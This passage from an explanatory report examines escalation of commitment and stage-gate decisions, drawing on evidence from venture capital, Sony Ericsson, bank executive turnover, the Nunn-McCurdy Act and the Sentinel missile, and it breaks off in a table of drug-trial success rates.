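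Weak start-ups may drop out early, which would give firms good reason to terminate fewer of the survivors. Declining returns count against this explanation but don't rule it out, because older start-ups are usually less risky and investors may accept a lower return from them. Guler's dissertation, *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, offers a more direct test, with data from 1989 to 2001. If investors stop at the right time, their decisions should follow the same pattern over the rounds as the start-ups' successes. Guler found that the two patterns differed systematically.

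Guler's interviews with investors and start-up managers suggested that individual bias explained only part of this. Firms that had invested together pressed one another to continue, and relations between partners in the same firm and the limited life of each fund also mattered. She concludes that safeguards against individual bias may create political pressures. For instance, a vote of all the partners may restrain one who has become too attached to a start-up, but it also gives them a reason to trade favours.

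Concern for reputation can also discourage investors from stopping. In AVC's *Sunk Costs*, a venture investor advises ignoring past spending. Yet the investor's firm had followed every one of its seed investments with another round. Seed investments are small early stakes that investors sometimes describe as options. A firm that follows up only one in ten becomes known for it and may see fewer good start-ups afterwards. According to AVC's *MBA Mondays Reblog* (2015), the firm knew that some of these later investments were poor and deliberately kept them small. The policy may well be rational for the firm as a whole, but the right to stop adds no value to an individual investment if the firm never uses it.

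Guler also found that venture capital firms didn't differ in how well they managed successful investments, but differed significantly in their ability to end failing ones, and that this ability predicted their long-run performance. In a related chapter, *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (2007), she reports that a firm's experience in the start-up's industry, its experience taking companies public and its closeness to the start-up helped explain how it treated unsuccessful start-ups, but not successful ones. She suggests that signs of failure are more ambiguous than signs of progress, which fits Adner and Levinthal's point that nobody can prove failure.

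McGrath later called Guler's main finding "sobering" for people who, like her, had recommended shutting down weak projects ruthlessly. She wrote that if professional investors find this hard, one might expect ordinary companies to be far worse at it.

### Newer evidence from start-ups

Cumming, Schwienbacher and Zhang (2024), in *The Performance Puzzle in Venture Capital and Private Equity Style Drifts*, studied investments by US firms from 1980 to 2020. They compared investments within a fund's stated mandate with those outside it, such as an early-stage fund putting money into a mature company. Companies that received an investment outside the mandate were about 2.3 percentage points more likely to go public if the fund was investing in them for the first time, but about 1.6 points less likely if it had already invested in them.

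Cumming and colleagues attribute the second result mainly to escalation. Their evidence is indirect, because they observed where funds invested and how the companies ended up, but not whether investors ignored bad news. The raw difference for follow-on investments was also small, at 13.6% against 14.1%.

By contrast, *Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation* (Parry, 2025) finds that staging often stops companies too soon. Parry estimates that about 40% of US venture-backed start-ups first funded between 2005 and 2015 closed when they were still worth continuing. In Parry's model, investors pay in small instalments because founders may hide failure. A good start-up can then run out of money before it finds an investor for the next round. To reduce this risk, early investors provide more money at a time, which also lets failing start-ups last longer. Parry estimates that 12% of the start-ups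 with money left from their last round should already have closed.

These figures depend heavily on the model, since nobody can observe what a closed start-up would have achieved. Wasteful continuation in the model comes from founders who hide failure, so the model can't test Guler's explanation that investors persist for political reasons. The two findings are compatible, because existing investors may be slow to leave while new ones are slow to join. A project inside a large company usually doesn't need a new outside investor for each stage, so continuing too long is probably the greater danger there.

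### Escalation through the gates at Sony Ericsson

In *Stage-Gate Escalation*, Klingebiel and Esser (2020) studied how the former phone maker Sony Ericsson divided its resources among projects. The company had a stage-gate process meant to keep early commitments small, but projects escalated through it in three ways.

*Stage-Gate Escalation* describes a company where so much was uncertain in the early stages that gatekeepers could hardly show a business case to be wrong. Better information became available later, but by then people were more focused on completing the project and less interested in updating the case. When someone did revise a business case downwards, the extra attention seemed to make the company less likely to stop the project. This is only one company, but its experience suggests that executives who examine a troubled project may start trying to rescue it.

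In the worked example, the $20 million of research showed exactly what the product was worth. Sony Ericsson's cheap early stages didn't provide information that good. A company in this position has to spend more before it can learn enough to stop, and by then it may be more eager to finish.

### A date, a test and someone willing to stop

A project usually continues unless someone ends it, unlike a share option, which expires unless its owner pays to use it. A company can reverse this default by approving money only up to a fixed date. Work then stops unless the gatekeepers approve more, even if they cancel the meeting or leave it without a decision. Zardkoohi's point about timing is a reason to let gatekeepers extend the date, but each extension should require a decision and a recorded reason.

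The company also needs to set a test before the first stage begins. In the example, it should stop if the research shows the product will be worth less than the $100 million still to spend. Drug developers come closer to this than most, because they choose a trial's main measure of success before they see the results. McGrath and colleagues are right that a team may learn something the test didn't cover. The company could let the team propose a new project based on that discovery, with its own forecast and budget, while still counting the original test as failed.

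Setting a date and a test achieves little if the people who can stop the project don't want to, as Lafarge's waiver showed. The gatekeeper needs the power to cut off the money and something to gain by using it. An executive who oversees many projects is better placed to stop one than a manager whose career depends on it, especially if other projects need the same funds. In Guler's dissertation, venture capital firms with less spare money seemed better at ending failing investments, perhaps because another round for one start-up left less for the others.

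## Does giving the decision to someone else help?

The projects at Essilor and Lafarge ended only after new managers took charge. In 1987, Staw and Ross recommended that companies make such a change deliberately, either by replacing the manager partway through a project or by having one person decide to start it and someone else decide whether to continue. If people escalate to justify their own decisions, as Staw's investment exercise seemed to show, someone with nothing to justify should find it easier to stop. But later attempts to repeat that exercise gave mixed results, so the remedy needs direct evidence that it works.

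### Tests with managers

Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested the advice on 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm. In their scenario, the firm had set aside $100,000 to win a $1 million sale. It had spent $60,000, and the client now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. Participants could stop, or spend the other $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering the whole $100,000. Continuing would lose $80,000 on average, compared with $60,000 for stopping.

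In a study by Barton and colleagues, half the participants read that they had authorised the spending themselves, and half that a predecessor had. Some then read that whoever authorised it had shown good judgement, and others that this person had shown poor judgement. The researchers also asked each participant for the lowest chance of success at which they would continue.

| Who authorised the spending | Feedback | Chose to continue | Lowest acceptable chance of success (average) |
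|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Good judgement | 21 of 31 (68%) | 29% |
| The participant | Poor judgement | 9 of 29 (31%) | 49% |
| A predecessor | Good judgement | 11 of 28 (39%) | 41% |
| A predecessor | Poor judgement | 15 of 30 (50%) | 40% |

Giving the decision to someone else made little difference overall. Half of those who had authorised the spending continued it, compared with 45% of those who had inherited it. Handing over the decision helped only when the original decision-maker had received praise.

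The last column is more encouraging. If p is the chance of success, continuing costs (1 − p) × $100,000 on average, which equals the $60,000 cost of stopping when p is 40%. People who had inherited the decision wanted almost exactly a 40% chance of success before they would continue, whatever the feedback. People who had made the original decision accepted too low a chance after praise and wanted too high a chance after criticism. But individual answers varied widely, and nearly half of those who had inherited the decision still chose to continue at 20%.

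Barton and colleagues concluded that a firm might do better to keep the original manager and describe disappointing results in negative terms. This is risky advice, because managers who expect blame have a reason to hide the results. The wording of the options may also have caused some of the difference in the experiment, because people who read praise saw the options described as money saved or earned back, while people who read criticism saw them described as losses.

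In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) found that senior executives had a strong bias towards continuing with failing new products. The researchers tested five ways to reduce it. Giving the executives better information did little, as did having them commit at launch to a stopping rule of their own. Committing them in advance to a predetermined rule worked better, and so did bringing in a new person to make the decision. The new person was slightly more effective than the predetermined rule, but neither removed the bias completely.

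A company that sets a test before a project begins should therefore not leave the sponsor to write it. It can also combine the two methods by having a new gatekeeper apply a rule that neither she nor the sponsor can change at the meeting.

### New bank executives and old loans

Banks provide better evidence of what people do with real money. A bank that keeps lending to a failing borrower is much like a company that keeps funding a failing project, and banks record both the loans and the losses.

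In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. When senior executives left, the banks later set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off. Larger write-offs didn't predict departures, which counts against the idea that bad loans drove the executives out. Still, some executives may have left because they knew about losses the bank hadn't yet recorded. A new executive also has a selfish reason to write off many loans early, since her predecessor gets the blame and her later results look better.

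Tantri (2025), in *The Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending During A Crisis*, avoids much of this problem by studying departures unrelated to performance. Chief executives of India's government-controlled banks must retire at 60, and 11 of the 27 banks changed chief executive for this reason during the global financial crisis. In August 2008, the central bank allowed banks to renegotiate loans without recording them as bad. A chief executive appointed before the crisis could use this to protect his reported profits, but a newcomer had less reason to, because the losses would probably appear later in his own term.

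Tantri classed a borrower as weak if its earnings hadn't covered its interest payments in the year before the crisis. Banks with a new chief executive were 1.1 percentage points less likely to lend to a weak borrower in a given quarter, a 28.9% drop from a base of about 3.8%. They were also 29.6% less likely to renegotiate a weak borrower's loan.

New chief executives didn't always behave differently from their predecessors. In normal times, they treated weak borrowers much the same way. During the crisis, those who took over banks short of capital also put off admitting losses, because admitting them could have threatened the bank's survival. Changing the decision-maker may make little difference if the new one has as much to lose from stopping as the old one did.

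Outside banking, the evidence is harder to interpret. *Escalation of Commitment and CEO Departures* (Chulkov and Barron, 2021) examined more than 3,000 US firms between 1992 and 2018. Firms tended to start discontinuing operations after a chief executive left unexpectedly, but not after a planned succession or a departure due to illness. If a new chief executive were enough, closures should have followed those departures too. Chulkov and Barron suggest that some chief executives conceal a failing investment and leave before anyone discovers it. In that case, unplanned departures happen at firms that already have more to close, so the closures are weak evidence about the effect of a new decision-maker.

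### When the successor is attached too

A successor may feel the need to defend a decision she didn't make. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) tested this in three small experiments in *Vicarious Entrapment*. In the first, 55 students took over a version of Staw's investment exercise from someone who had put $5 million into a division that then did badly. The researchers told some students to imagine how that person had thought and felt, and others to stay objective. Those who imagined the person's point of view gave the failing division about 0.6 standard deviations more of the next $10 million.

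In the second experiment, 54 students set the pay rise and holiday of a poorly performing employee whom someone else had hired, and the effect was of similar size. In the third experiment, 33 economics students first wrote about a time when they had worked either with others or alone. Those who wrote about working with others then invested about one standard deviation more in the failing division. They also felt worse about themselves after seeing the results, although somebody else had made the original choice.

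These samples are too small to estimate the size of the effect reliably. None of the experiments included people who had made the first decision themselves, so we can't tell whether an attached successor escalates as much as the original sponsor. But the finding is a reason to doubt the common practice of handing the decision to a close colleague of the original decision-maker.

In experiments challenging the responsibility effect, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that people who hadn't chosen the project but preferred it anyway reinvested about as much as those who had chosen it. A company that hands the decision to someone else who likes the project should therefore expect little change.

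Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, tested the remedy more directly, with mixed results. The first of their two experiments found no evidence that any benefit was stable over time, and Chulkov and Barron cite the work as casting doubt on the usefulness of reassigning responsibility. Any benefit might plausibly fade because a new gatekeeper who has approved a project has her own decision to justify at the next gate.

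Hiring a reviewer from outside the company may reduce such attachments. Loh, Coyte and Cheng (2019), in *Is a fresh pair of eyes always better?*, asked people to play consultants reviewing an unprofitable project that its manager had decided to continue. Some played employees from elsewhere in the company and others played outsiders. Participants were asked either to check only whether the manager had followed procedure, or to also tell top management about any concerns.

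Asking the internal consultants to report concerns made them less likely to disagree with the manager and less willing to take their concerns to senior management. The request made no difference to the external consultants. Loh and colleagues argue that the request made employees feel they had to choose between their task and their colleagues. The study was a role-play, and a real internal reviewer with an established reporting line might behave differently.

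Outsiders also need to know what they are deciding. Loh and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Kadous and Sedor in which external consultants were more likely to recognise a project's problems if their task was to decide whether it should continue. Outsiders hired to check the paperwork may therefore miss problems that should have led the company to kill the project.

### What the new decision-maker gets to see

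A separate gatekeeper still depends on information from people who want the project to continue, and separation may make those people less honest. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) found in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* that small-business loan officers proposed inflated credit ratings for their clients when someone else in the bank had to check their work. Loh and colleagues also report a 2016 finding by Brüggen and Luft that having different people make the first and later funding decisions can increase the understatement of costs at the start.

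McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, found that closer monitoring and changing the decision-maker reduced escalation in commercial lending. But some lenders, faced with the prospect of intervention, refused to downgrade risky borrowers and increased their commitment to them. McNamara and colleagues call this "intervention avoidance".

At a bank in Argentina, by contrast, loan officers were more honest when they expected a successor. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied officers who rated their corporate clients each month from 1 (safest) to 5. The bank recommended that no officer keep a client for more than three years. After controlling for other banks' ratings, firms rated 2 at the end of the second year, when a change of officer was unlikely, were no more likely to default than firms rated 1. At the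 end of the third year, when a change was likely, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default. The ratings were much more informative by then, even for clients who stayed with the same officer.

The officers had good reason to hide bad news until then. Downgrading a client in the third year cut the number of firms under an officer's management by 15%. But the damage to her career was two to four times as large if her successor exposed the problem, so she was better off reporting it before she left. The successor could report bad news in her first six months without harming her own career.

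The two banks may have had different results because they brought in the second person for different reasons. The lenders McNamara and colleagues studied could apparently avoid intervention by keeping a borrower's rating high, whereas an officer in Argentina could expect a successor after three years whatever she reported. This suggests that a company should schedule independent reviews in advance as well as calling them when a project leader reports trouble, because a leader has a reason not to report trouble if that is the only thing that leads to a review.

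### Judging the decision instead of the result

A company can also leave the same person in charge and change how it judges her. If her bosses care only about results, stopping a project guarantees a failure, while continuing leaves some chance of success. If they judge how carefully she weighed the evidence, she can stop one and still get a good review.

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways to reduce escalation and found that three worked best: judging decision-makers on their process instead of their results, making bad outcomes less threatening, and setting minimum targets that, if missed, would lead to a change of policy.

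The evidence for judging managers on their process has since weakened. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) matched the original study's materials and procedure as closely as they could, but didn't reproduce its effects. FORRT's entry on *Deescalation strategies* lists the replication as failed. Judging the process may still be fairer, since a good decision can turn out badly, but a company shouldn't rely on it to stop bad projects.

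The advice to make failure less threatening is also in doubt. In the experiment by Barton and colleagues, telling people that their original decision had been sensible made them more willing to continue. They also saw less risk in spending more, so perhaps reassurance about the past made the future look safer. To avoid this, a company could try telling a sponsor that stopping won't harm her career, without telling her that the project was a good idea.

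Minimum targets have more support, since Boulding and colleagues also found that a predetermined rule helped. But rules that executives in their study set themselves didn't help much, so it probably matters who sets the target.

### Do outsiders stop good projects?

One objection to giving someone else the decision is that the sponsor knows the project best. An outsider may mistake a temporary setback for failure, or kill a good project because she gains nothing from its success. In the poker experiments described earlier, people who hadn't made the first bets were more likely to quit when they should have continued.

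Two results in Tantri's study count against the explanation that the longer-serving chief executives simply knew which weak borrowers would recover. When the central bank later audited the banks' loans, it found more understated losses at the banks that had kept their chief executives. Firms that borrowed during the crisis from banks with new chief executives also later increased their investment faster than firms that borrowed from banks with old ones. One would expect the reverse if the old chief executives had been rescuing sound companies with temporary problems.

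But new bank executives can also be too cautious. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri, 2019) also used retirements at Indian banks to study new chief executives. Incoming chief executives set aside more for future bad loans and cut lending. The banks' share prices then fell, perhaps because investors thought the banks were turning away good business.

The most detailed evidence on an outsider's judgement comes from mortgages. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) analysed about 76,000 applications to a large European bank. Loan officers earned more for lending more, and could approve safer applications alone. Riskier ones needed approval from a risk manager, who had a fixed salary and whose department took the blame for excessive defaults. The risk managers never spoke to the applicants, and relied on the application documents and what the loan officer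 told them.

Berg compared similar applications on either side of the threshold and found that involving a risk manager cut defaults by more than half. Defaults also fell sharply for the types of loan that began to need a risk manager's approval when the bank tightened its rules in May 2009. Loan officers could sometimes avoid a review by changing the figures they entered, but Berg found similar results after allowing for this. These were new loans, so the risk managers had no sunk costs to ignore. Deciding whether to continue a failing project may be harder.

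The risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw, so a gate can do a lot of good while approving most of what it reviews. But it might also reject good applications. As an invented example, suppose 50 of 1,000 risky loans would default. The risk managers reject 200, and only 20 of the remaining 800 (2.5%) default. They have avoided 30 defaults but turned away 170 borrowers who would have repaid. If the rejections explain the whole improvement, they are worthwhile only when a default costs more than about 5.7 times what a good loan earns.

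How many good projects a gatekeeper should be willing to reject depends on how much harm approving a bad one would do. If a bad launch would cost only slightly more than a good one would earn, a nervous outsider could easily do more harm than an optimistic sponsor.

Changing the decision-maker doesn't always reduce approvals. In Argentina, the bank lent more on average as a change of loan officer approached, apparently because it could trust the ratings. New officers' ratings predicted default as well as those of the officers they replaced, so the new officers don't seem to have invented bad news to impress their bosses. According to Loh and colleagues, a later study by Boulding and two co-authors found that keeping the same decision-maker can be better when a company plans investments using real-options analysis.

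A company can use the sponsor's knowledge without letting her decide. She can present the evidence, answer questions and correct mistakes in the gatekeeper's reasoning, but not vote. An exit champion inside the project can argue for ending it in the same way.

### When separation is likely to work

A separate gatekeeper is most likely to help under four conditions. Researchers have tested some of these, though mostly in banks or made-up scenarios rather than at real stage gates.

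| Condition | Tested or inferred? |
|---|---|
| The gatekeeper has no stake in the launch | Tested for new mortgages by Berg, where the second person also had a reason to avoid losses. Inferred for projects already under way. |
| She has no loyalty to the sponsor | Tested by Gunia and colleagues in small student experiments, and by Loh and colleagues in a role-play. |
| She sees the raw evidence | Inferred. Brown and colleagues and McNamara and colleagues found that lenders distorted their reports, but they didn't test whether direct access to the evidence solves the problem. |
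| She pays no penalty for stopping | Partly tested. Hertzberg and colleagues found that career penalties discouraged bad news. That removing them would lead a gatekeeper to stop more bad projects is inferred. |

Banks partly meet the third condition. Community Banking Connections' *The Importance of Loan Risk Rating Systems* describes US safety standards that require certain banks to have "independent, ongoing credit review", with the results going to management and the board. A manufacturer could likewise have its test laboratory send results directly to the gatekeepers, before the project team summarises them.

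Cooper's gatekeepers only partly meet these conditions. Most of them didn't start the project, but they work with the sponsor, read papers her team prepared and may have promised the product to customers. The firm could add a gatekeeper from another division whose pay doesn't depend on the launch, and replace that gatekeeper after a few gates, before she has too many past approvals to defend.

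## Why are US weapons programmes rarely cancelled after cost breaches?

Congress has written one stage gate into law. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982, the US Department of Defense must tell Congress when the cost of a major weapons programme rises past set limits. Since 2009, the department has also had to cancel any programme that exceeds those limits by a large enough margin, unless the Secretary of Defense certifies in writing that it should continue. This makes cancellation the default instead of continuation, but the department nearly always lets the programme continue.

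### How the law measures cost growth

The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016) explains the two measures the law uses. Programme acquisition unit cost is the total cost of development, procurement and construction, divided by the number of units. Procurement unit cost counts only procurement costs. The department compares each measure with two baselines. The original baseline is the estimate it made before full development began, and the current baseline is the latest approved revision.

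A breach occurs when either measure passes the limit for either baseline. The limits, from the U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions; applicability of reporting requirements; constant base year dollars*, leave out general inflation:

| | Significant breach | Critical breach |
|---|---|---|
| Above the current baseline | 15% | 25% |
| Above the original baseline | 30% | 50% |

Congress added the original baseline in 2006 because the department could avoid a breach by revising its estimate. Suppose an aircraft was meant to cost $100 million, the department raised the baseline to $124 million, and the cost then reached $152 million. The cost is only 23% above the current baseline but 52% above the original, so the breach is critical.

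Unit cost includes money the department has already spent. When the department cut its order for Small Diameter Bombs from 24,000 to 12,600, the price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000. But it had to spread the development costs over about half as many bombs, so the programme acquisition unit cost rose by 17%, a significant breach. A breach is a good reason to review a programme, but it doesn't show whether the remaining money would be well spent.

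### What the Secretary has to certify

A significant breach only has to be reported. After a critical breach, the department must find the causes and estimate the cost of finishing the programme, of finishing it with reduced requirements, and of reasonable alternatives. The U.S. Code then requires the Secretary to end the programme or certify five things:

1. Continuing the programme is essential to national security.
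2. No alternative would meet the military requirement acceptably at less cost.
3. The Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, the department's head of cost analysis, has found the new estimates reasonable.
4. The programme matters more than those whose funding the department must cut to pay for it.
5. The programme's management is adequate to control unit costs.

When the department certifies a programme, it must also restructure it to address the causes of the cost growth and withdraw its latest milestone approval. Until the programme receives a new approval, the department can't sign new contracts or extend old ones, except those needed for the restructuring. Congress later relaxed some of these requirements for programmes whose unit cost rose mainly because the department chose to buy a different quantity.

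Certification is therefore a waiver, usually combined with an order to recycle.

### How often a breach ends a programme

In *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011), Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 74 cost breaches between 1997 and 2009, 39 of them critical. They involved 47 of the Defense Department's 134 major programmes. The department refused to recertify only two programmes, a Navy missile defence system and the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter. It also ended five others that had breached, but GAO could not tell whether the breach was the reason.

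The Congressional Research Service counted 24 critical breaches from 2007 to 2015 and named three programmes that were later cancelled: the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, the VH-71 presidential helicopter and a set of radios for military vehicles.

| Period | Programmes cancelled | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2009 | 2 not recertified | 39 critical breaches | 5% |
| 1997–2009 | 7, including the five unclear cases | 47 programmes with any breach | 15% |
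| 2007–2015 | 3 | 24 critical breaches | 12.5% |
| 1997–2015, both counts combined | 4 | 53 critical breaches | 7.5% |

The last row gives the best estimate of the kill rate at this gate because it removes the overlap between the two counts and includes one breach that the department later reclassified as critical. If the department let the other 49 continue, its waiver rate was about 92%.

*Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, by the watchdog group POGO, gives a different figure of four terminations among 37 programmes since 2007. But the 37 are breaches, not programmes, and 13 of them were significant rather than critical. The fourth termination is probably the Navy missile defence system that the Defense Department cancelled in 2001.

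More recent figures are incomplete. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) lists 12 critical breaches in the ten years from 2012 but does not give the number of those programmes that the Department of Defense cancelled.

### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is a nuclear missile meant to replace the Minuteman III, which the US Air Force has kept in silos for more than fifty years. The department approved full development in September 2020, at the gate called Milestone B. The whole programme, including silos and launch centres, was expected to cost about $77.7 billion. According to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026), its projected cost had risen to about $160 billion when the department declared a critical breach in January 2024. Most of the increase came from construction.

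That was an increase of 106%, or 81% if the programme is restructured and costs $140.9 billion, as the department estimates. These percentages are for total cost, but the cost per missile rises by the same percentage if the number of missiles stays the same. Both increases are well above the 50% limit.

In July 2024, the Defense Department decided that Sentinel was too important to national security to cancel. By law it also had to make the other four findings, including that the programme's management was adequate. It withdrew the Milestone B approval and told the Air Force to restructure the programme. Thirteen months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put Sentinel under a new official with authority over several major weapons. That may have been a sensible part of the restructuring, but it suggests that the finding about management was too favourable.

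The biggest change is that the Air Force now intends to build new silos instead of converting the old Minuteman ones, as it had planned. The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos* quotes an official notice of 9 October 2026 saying that the original approach "could not be carried forward". The Air Force expects to finish the environmental review of the new plan in spring 2028.

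In February 2026, GAO found that the Air Force and its contractor, Northrop Grumman, had still not settled Sentinel's software design or a delivery schedule (Military Times, *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks*, 2026). It also said that Minuteman might have to stay in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. This weakens the case that Sentinel had no alternative, at least for a while. But GAO warned about the supply of parts for Minuteman test flights, so keeping the old missile is risky too.

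The Air Force aimed to get new Milestone B approval by the end of 2026. In the spring, the general in charge told senators that a cost estimate would be ready by summer, according to Defense Daily's *Sentinel Cost Estimate To Be Provided This Summer*. In September, Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that the new figures were still not ready.

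Work continued in the meantime. The Air Force began building a training centre for missile crews in August, according to Eurasia Review's *Sentinel ICBM Program Gains Momentum*, and the department set up a task force with the Army's engineers to support construction. The Air Force also asked for $4.5 billion for development in the 2027 budget. In December, Northrop Grumman said the Air Force had approved a first flight for 2027.

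Withdrawing an approval therefore doesn't stop a programme. Whoever decides on the new Milestone B will do so after engineers have assembled a missile for tests and construction has begun on a training centre. The Air Force has meanwhile declared its original silo plan unachievable.

### A helicopter the Army gave up

The Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter had a significant cost breach in 2007 and a critical one in 2008. The Army had expected to start production quickly by using a helicopter frame that Bell Helicopter was building for commercial customers. GAO reports that the commercial business didn't materialise, so the main assumption behind the cost estimate no longer held.

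The department's head of acquisition, John Young, cancelled the programme after consulting senior Army officials. The Army secretary, Pete Geren, said the cost and schedule on which the contract was based were no longer valid, and the Army would meet the need in another way.

Young did this in 2008, before the law made termination the default after a critical breach. It seems to have mattered more that the Army accepted the decision and thought it could get a helicopter elsewhere. The Air Force, by contrast, still wanted Sentinel, and the department had no other new land-based missile ready to replace Minuteman.

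### Why certification is the usual result

Officials can easily assert that a weapon is essential to national security, because the law sets no test for this. They can also confuse needing a type of weapon with needing a particular programme. The United States may need land-based missiles, for example, but not at any price. The cost analyst's finding is more precise, but it concerns only whether the estimate is reasonable, so an accurate estimate would satisfy the requirement however high the cost.

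The comparison with alternatives comes after the department has already spent money on the programme. Suppose a programme meant to cost $10 billion will now cost $15 billion, and the department has already spent $6 billion of that. An alternative would cost $11 billion from scratch. If the original estimate had been accurate, the department would have seen that the alternative was $4 billion cheaper. Now it needs only $9 billion to finish the original programme, so switching would cost $2 billion more. The Secretary would be right to certify the programme, although the department should have chosen the alternative years earlier.

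Many breaches occur at about this point. Of the 37 from 2007 to 2015, 20 came after production had begun. When senators debated the original proposal in 1981, John Tower compared it to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". By the time production begins, an alternative has probably gone without funding for years, and the law requires only a rough estimate of its cost. The process is also slow, taking up to 285 days from when a programme manager suspects a critical breach to when the Secretary certifies the programme.

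Jobs give members of Congress a reason to keep a programme going. Sentinel's silos and command centres are spread across five states. The Russian Interfax report *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel* cites Northrop Grumman's figures of 500 suppliers around the country and more than 10,000 workers. This circumstantial evidence shows why a cancellation would be unpopular, but not that anyone certified Sentinel to protect jobs.

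The Secretary of Defense, who decides whether a programme continues after a critical cost breach, also runs the department that wants the weapon. Ending one programme should be easier for someone who oversees many, and the law requires the Secretary to compare it with others competing for the same money. But the services that want the programme supply much of the evidence, and the chief cost analyst works for the Secretary.

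Changes of administration offer a rough test of whether officials find it easier to report problems they inherited. GAO found many breaches in 2001 and 2009, both first years of a new administration. The department said several programmes breached in 2001 because new leaders funded them according to higher, independent cost estimates. The new bank executives behaved similarly when they admitted to more bad loans than their predecessors. But the department also skipped its usual annual cost reports during both transitions, which may have moved some breaches into those years.

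### Could the law work without many cancellations?

McCurdy didn't expect the law to cancel programmes automatically. He thought the prospect of bad publicity would force senior officials to ask whether a programme was still worth its higher cost. If that works, managers should control costs better and there should be fewer breaches.

Breaches fell from about 5.7 a year between 1997 and 2009 to 2.4 a year in the ten years from 2012. The earlier average is inflated because the new baseline in 2006 exposed a backlog of old cost growth, but it is still about 4.3 a year without the 27 breaches of 2005 and 2006. The Congressional Research Service says few analysts credit the Act for the fall. It lists other possible reasons, including tighter budgets, better cost estimates, fewer new programmes and steadier leadership.

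Managers can also avoid a breach without controlling costs. The Marine Corps reportedly cut a planned purchase of attack helicopters from 105 to 58, and the programme manager said this was to avoid a critical breach. GAO found that if the limits applied to research and development costs alone, nine more programmes would have had critical breaches in 2009. The law generally doesn't cover programmes on a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. In its 2026 review of weapons programmes, GAO put planned spending on 23 of the most expensive middle-tier programmes at $49 billion or more. If expensive programmes take that route, there will be fewer breaches even if costs don't fall.

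There is better evidence that a breach can force a programme to change. Sentinel's new silo plan is a major change, and the department estimated that the restructured programme would cost about $19 billion less than it would have without restructuring. But restructuring doesn't always prevent another breach. The Navy's Remote Minehunting System breached in 2009 and again in 2015. Of the 47 programmes in GAO's study, 18 breached more than once, including a missile-warning satellite system that did so four times. Most of those breaches came before the law required restructuring, so they are weak evidence of how the present rules work.

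The department may also drop weak programmes before they breach, and it does end some outside the breach process. In its 2027 budget request, the Space Force proposed ending a missile-warning satellite programme that had cost it more than $3 billion, because it preferred new satellites in lower orbits. Defense Daily's *Space Force Again Moves To Terminate Next-Generation Missile Warning Polar Satellite Program* describes this as a renewed attempt. Such decisions could reduce the number of breaches, but they can't explain why so few critical breaches end in cancellation, because every programme in that count has already exceeded its cost limit.

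Some of those programmes may still have been worth continuing. When the Army cut its order for Excalibur artillery shells from 30,000 to 6,264 because it needed fewer, the unit cost roughly tripled while the total cost fell by 36%. The higher unit cost alone would have been a poor reason to cancel the programme. But officials can also use a smaller order to excuse other problems. The department blamed the DDG-1000 destroyer's breach on a cut from ten ships to three. Its later analysis found that the programme had also relied on ten new technologies, four of them immature at the start.

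Many breaches probably begin with a Milestone B approval that should have been refused. GAO reported that the Department of Defense often underestimated development costs at the start, sometimes by 30 to 40%. A 2017 RAND study, as summarised by the Congressional Research Service, found that Air Force programmes with extreme cost growth had typically received Milestone B approval too early. Being stricter at Milestone B would stop weak programmes before most of the money is spent, when an alternative can still compete fairly.

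## Why do drug trials stop most candidates?

Drug companies apply their hardest test before they have spent most of a project's money. Between seven and fourteen of every hundred drugs that enter human trials reach the market, depending on how researchers count.

### Three phases and a regulator

A company first tests a possible drug on cells and animals. If the results look good enough, it moves on to people:

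1. Phase I checks whether the drug is safe and at what dose, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers.
2. Phase II is the first serious test of whether the drug works against a particular disease, in up to a few hundred patients.
3. Phase III tests it in hundreds or thousands of patients, often against an existing treatment.

Between phases, the company's own managers decide whether to continue. After phase III, the company applies for approval from a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, and can't sell the drug without it.

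*Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) found that the median trial lasts 1.6 years in phase I, 2.9 in phase II and 3.8 in phase III. Phase III costs $50 million to $250 million per drug, and stopping in phase II is much cheaper, according to Epistemic AI (2026), which sells software for analysing drug research. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the average cost of taking a late-stage drug from discovery to launch at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $1.19 billion in 2010.

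### How many drugs get through

The best-known recent figures come from BIO's *New Clinical Development Success Rates 2011-2020 Report*, which the biotechnology trade association produced with two other organisations. They followed 9,704 programmes, where a programme is one drug for one disease. The table compares their results, as given by Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, with newer ones from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

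| Step | Success rate, 2011–2020 | Success rate, 2014–2023 | Stopped per 1,000 entering phase I (2011–2020 rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I to phase II | 52.0% | 47% | 480 |
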